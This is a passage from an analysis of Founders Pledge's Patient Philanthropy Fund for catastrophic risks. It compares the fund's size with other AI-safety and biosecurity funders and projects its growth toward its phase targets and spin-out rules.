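In an earlier exchange, Trammell commented on Tristan Cook's model of when funders should spend on AI safety. In the model, funders can spend their remaining money after a "fire alarm", when safety research may do more good per dollar than before. This is close to the PPF's strategy, but Trammell found a flaw in how Cook had modelled it, and Cook had not recalculated the results. The model is therefore weak evidence for this part of the strategy.

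### Splitting donations between the two funds

Ruhl and Barnes use two fictional startup founders to illustrate Founders Pledge's advice to give to both the GCR Fund and the PPF. Alex expects powerful AI to resemble current systems, thinks today's safety work is useful, and gives 80% to the GCR Fund and 20% to the PPF. Bo expects powerful AI to be fundamentally different and to arrive suddenly, creating an urgent need for money, and gives 20% to the GCR Fund and 80% to the PPF. Since 2022, the most capable AI systems have continued to come from machine learning, which favours Alex's assumptions over Bo's.

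Ruhl and Barnes acknowledge a problem with this advice. A donor who thinks one fund will do even 2% more good per dollar would maximise the expected benefit by giving everything to that fund. Ruhl and Barnes reply that such a small difference is unlikely to be reliable when both estimates are so uncertain. But uncertainty alone doesn't make splitting better. Splitting makes more sense for donors who want to avoid the worst outcomes, or who give enough that each extra dollar to the same fund does noticeably less good.

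The split is also an imperfect hedge against fast AI progress. In 2025, Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk programme focused on reducing competition between the United States, China and Russia. It paid for some work on AI, including diplomatic talks, journalism and placing technical experts in policy roles where AI and biosecurity overlap. But several of its grants concerned nuclear war. Donors who mainly want to pay for technical AI safety research now would need a different fund.

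## How the fund compares with other funders and with its own targets

The PPF is tiny compared with most funders that work on the same risks, but the size of the gap depends on which figures are used. The PPF's $3.25 million is a stock, the amount it holds at one moment, while a funder's yearly grants are a flow, the amount it pays out over a period. Comparing the two is like comparing one person's savings with another's yearly salary.

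One fair way to compare the PPF's assets with other funders' yearly grants is to estimate how much the PPF could sustainably give each year. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, it could give away about $160,000 a year without shrinking in real terms. Another is to calculate how long the PPF's money would last if it paid for another funder's grants.

### Yearly grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, then to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. These figures may leave out some of its work on catastrophic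 risks, such as AI policy.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned in March that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2025 round should pay out $34.92 million, of which about $9.7 million depends on recipients raising matching donations. SFF estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

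The public funds are much smaller. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* for the GCR Fund lists $1,676,315 of grants to ten recipients. Longview Philanthropy reported that 2,171 donors gave $1.5 million to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025. The money paid for six grants. The table's figure for the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports individual researchers, is older and less reliable. It comes from *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, a machine-compiled page on Longterm Wiki.

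| Funder | Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $416 million | Commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and to biosecurity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34.9 million | Expected payments from one grant round |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2023 | $6.67 million | All grants, from a weak source |
| GCR Fund | 2025 | $1.68 million | All grants |
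| Emerging Challenges Fund | 2025 | $1.5 million | Contributions, which paid for six grants |
| PPF | 2025 | $5,393 | One small annual grant |

The PPF's total assets would cover little more than a day of Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 spending on AI, or almost two years of grants at the GCR Fund's 2025 level. The PPF could spend $160,000 a year indefinitely, which is about a tenth of what the GCR Fund granted in 2025.

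The PPF's grants also look small compared with what the same charities receive from other funders. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR, about 100 times the PPF's grant that year, although $428,000 of that was a matching pledge. Founders Pledge lists £1.46 million of grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in its 2024 accounts. The PPF gave the centre $2,600 that year, less than 0.2% as much.

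Two of the public funds are closing. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, no longer accepts new donations. EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which will have full-time staff and make fast, early grants. EA Funds expects a surge in donations and thinks too few organisations are ready to use them.

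### Other pools of money

The PPF probably made up about 1.6% of the £129 million that the Founders Pledge group held at the end of 2024, down from probably about 4.5% of £38.4 million a year earlier. The PPF grew in 2024, but its share fell because the group held much more money from other donations, most of it due to go to other charities.

The GCR Fund, Founders Pledge's fund for immediate needs, is a closer comparison. It had $7.46 million available in December 2025, more than twice the PPF's latest value. Donors had given it $8.25 million that year, three-quarters of everything it had ever received. Founders Pledge expected to spend the vast majority of the balance in the following quarters.

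The new AI fortunes are far larger than the fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company listed on the stock market at a value of $2 trillion. Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion.

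These are share values, which could fall before anyone sells, and much of the money may go to other causes. Anthropic has named work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. But even a thousandth of a $100 billion fund would provide $100 million for catastrophic risks, about 30 times the size of the PPF.

### What can $3 million add?

The Patient Philanthropy Fund (PPF) could probably add very little to total funding for AI safety. Between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety and biosecurity grew almost sixfold, while the PPF grew by about a quarter in dollars. In late 2024, the whole PPF was worth about 1.3% of Coefficient Giving's commitments in these fields that year. By late 2026, it was worth about 0.3% of that year's commitments.

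Speed is also less of an advantage for the PPF than it was. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The PPF's committee has not yet shown that it can grant a large sum that quickly.

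Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is what most limits its work. The PPF has cash but no staff of its own, so it does little to relieve that shortage. Coefficient Giving believes that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time. This is a direct argument against the PPF's approach of waiting, at least for work on AI.

The PPF could matter more in a field that receives little of the new money. For now, the Transformative AI Fund will support biosecurity and nuclear risk work only where it overlaps with AI. In 2025, Founders Pledge and three other funders created the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Its first open call received nearly 500 applications, from which the consortium chose 12 projects to receive a total of $5.44 million. The PPF could have paid for about 60% of that round.

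The PPF's independence also has some value. Many of the new donors' fortunes depend on a few AI companies, so a crash in those companies' shares could make many of them give less at the same time. Some may also hesitate to fund work that would restrain the companies that made them rich. The PPF's global shares would also lose value in such a crash, but probably less.

The comparison could change over several decades. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that the founders of Good Ventures, its main funder, want to spend down their money in their lifetimes. If other large donors do the same, there may be less money for these risks in 2070 than there is now. If the PPF grows by 5% a year after inflation, it would have about $28 million in today's money by then. That would be a useful reserve if the field had shrunk, but small next to the new AI foundations if they had kept most of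 their wealth.

### The four-phase plan

Founders Pledge never expected the fund to stay this small. In its 2024 review, Founders Pledge set out four phases, each tied to the fund's size:

| Phase | Size | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | $1 million | Set up the legal structure, the first committee and an initial grantmaking policy |
| Early development | $1 million to $10 million | Make the first small grants, add one or two committee members and publish updated research |
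| Growth to maturity | $10 million to $100 million | Broaden the investments, add research partners and prepare for the spin-out |
| Spin-out | $100 million, or at least $10 million after ten years | Create an independent charity and hire staff |

The PPF is in the second phase. It has made its small grants, but the 2024 review and the fund's page in November 2026 list the same five committee members, so nobody seems to have joined in between. The page also links to no updated research on patient philanthropy, though Founders Pledge may have published some elsewhere.

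In November 2024, Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". Two years later, the fund had about a third of that. To meet the goal with investment returns of 10% a year, it would have needed about $3.3 million of new money in each of the two years. Donors had contributed only $1.97 million in total over the fund's first three years.

### How long would the targets take?

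The projections below start from $3.25 million in November 2026 and assume steady returns and no grants. The last column shows how much new money the fund would need at the end of each year to reach $10 million by its tenth anniversary in late 2031.

| Return a year | Value in late 2031 | Reaches $10 million | Reaches $100 million | New money needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $4.6 million | After about 17 years | After about 51 years | $0.95 million |
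| 8% | $4.8 million | After about 15 years | After about 45 years | $0.89 million |
| 10% | $5.2 million | After about 12 years | After about 36 years | $0.78 million |

Founders Pledge assumes a 7% return after inflation, but its targets appear not to be adjusted for inflation. If inflation averages about 3%, a 7% return after inflation is about 10% before it, so the 10% row is the one consistent with Founders Pledge's assumption. The 8% row corresponds to a return of about 5% after inflation, which is closer to the long-run return on global shares.

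None of the three rates would bring the fund to $10 million by late 2031 without new money. At 7%, it would need $0.95 million a year, about 25 times the most that seems to have entered its investments in 2024. Raising that much is possible, since the fund probably took in more in 2022, and the Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million in 2025 from donors who gave an average of about $690 each.

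A single large gift could make the projections irrelevant. At 7% a year, $3.9 million given now would bring the fund to $10 million by late 2031. Founders Pledge has attracted much larger gifts. In 2024, a non-member gave $40 million to its Climate Fund. The same amount would have taken the PPF straight into its third phase.

Founders Pledge projected that the fund would grow to $16 million in 2054 and $128 million in 2084, starting from $2 million, the lower of the review's two figures for the fund. If the fund instead grew from its latest value at a 7% real return, the rate suggested by US shares, it would reach about $22 million in 2054 and $164 million in 2084, in today's money. At 5%, the rate suggested by global shares, it would reach about $13 million and $55 million. Founders Pledge's projection for 2084 is therefore below the US-based figure but more than double the global one.

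Grants would lower these totals. The committee's grants have so far been too small to matter much, but granting 1% of the fund every year would leave it about 44% smaller in 2084 than if it made no grants. Annual grants of that size would, however, give outsiders more evidence of the committee's skill.

At the projected 7% a year, $2 million takes about 24 years to become $10 million. Founders Pledge hoped to reach that nearer target in a couple of years, so it must have expected several million dollars of new contributions.

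### Why contributions slowed

Founders Pledge does not explain the slowdown in its review or on the fund's page. The PPF grew by about £417,000 between November 2024 and the latest valuation, including investment gains. Unless its investments lost value, new contributions were less than that, and probably much less.

Some decline was predictable because the fund started with $1 million that its founding supporters had committed before the launch, and a new fund cannot repeat that every year. Founders Pledge has also acknowledged that faster AI progress made some donors reconsider waiting.

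Founders Pledge reports that contributions to its catastrophic-risk programme rose 277% in 2025, to $10.8 million, so donors had not generally lost interest in these risks. But they mostly chose to pay for current work. The GCR Fund received $8.25 million of the total, which left at most about $2.5 million for the PPF and members' direct gifts to recommended charities combined.

Giving What We Can also stopped recommending the PPF. It had recommended the fund because Founders Pledge, which runs it, evaluates charities for their impact. After investigating several evaluators in 2023, Giving What We Can limited its recommendations to funds run by those evaluators. It had not yet investigated Founders Pledge but expected to do so soon.

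By April 2026, Giving What We Can's page on Founders Pledge's fund no longer mentioned that plan, and it did not make clear whether the investigation had taken place.

Losing the recommendation may have reduced donations from the public, but it cannot explain the whole slowdown. The change came after the 2023 investigations, and the fund's inflow had apparently already dropped sharply in 2023. The change also would not have much effect on Founders Pledge's members, who can give through their accounts and have their own advisers. Measuring its effect would require figures for how much of the PPF's money came through Giving What We Can.

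### If ten years pass below $10 million

Founders Pledge has published two versions of the spin-out rule. In the 2024 review, the fund becomes independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million. The version on the fund's page doesn't include the $10 million minimum. The page is more recent, but it is a short summary and may have left the minimum out.

If the PPF has about $5 million in 2031, it would become independent under the rule on the page but stay with Founders Pledge under the one in the review. The review does not say whether Founders Pledge would then extend the deadline, wait for $10 million, or do something else.

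A minimum size for spinning out makes sense because an independent charity has to pay for its own staff, accounts and audit. If those cost $150,000 a year, they would take about 3.3% of a $4.6 million fund each year, nearly half of a 7% return, but only 1.5% of a $10 million fund and 0.15% of a $100 million one. Spinning out too early could therefore slow the fund's growth more than several years of weak fundraising would.

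Staying with Founders Pledge would avoid that cost, since the charity has promised to pay the fund's expenses until it becomes independent. That promise was meant to last about ten years but could then last for decades. At 7% a year and without new money, the fund would not reach the minimum until about 2043. Until then, it would still depend on the charity that created it, although it was designed to outlast the institutions around it.
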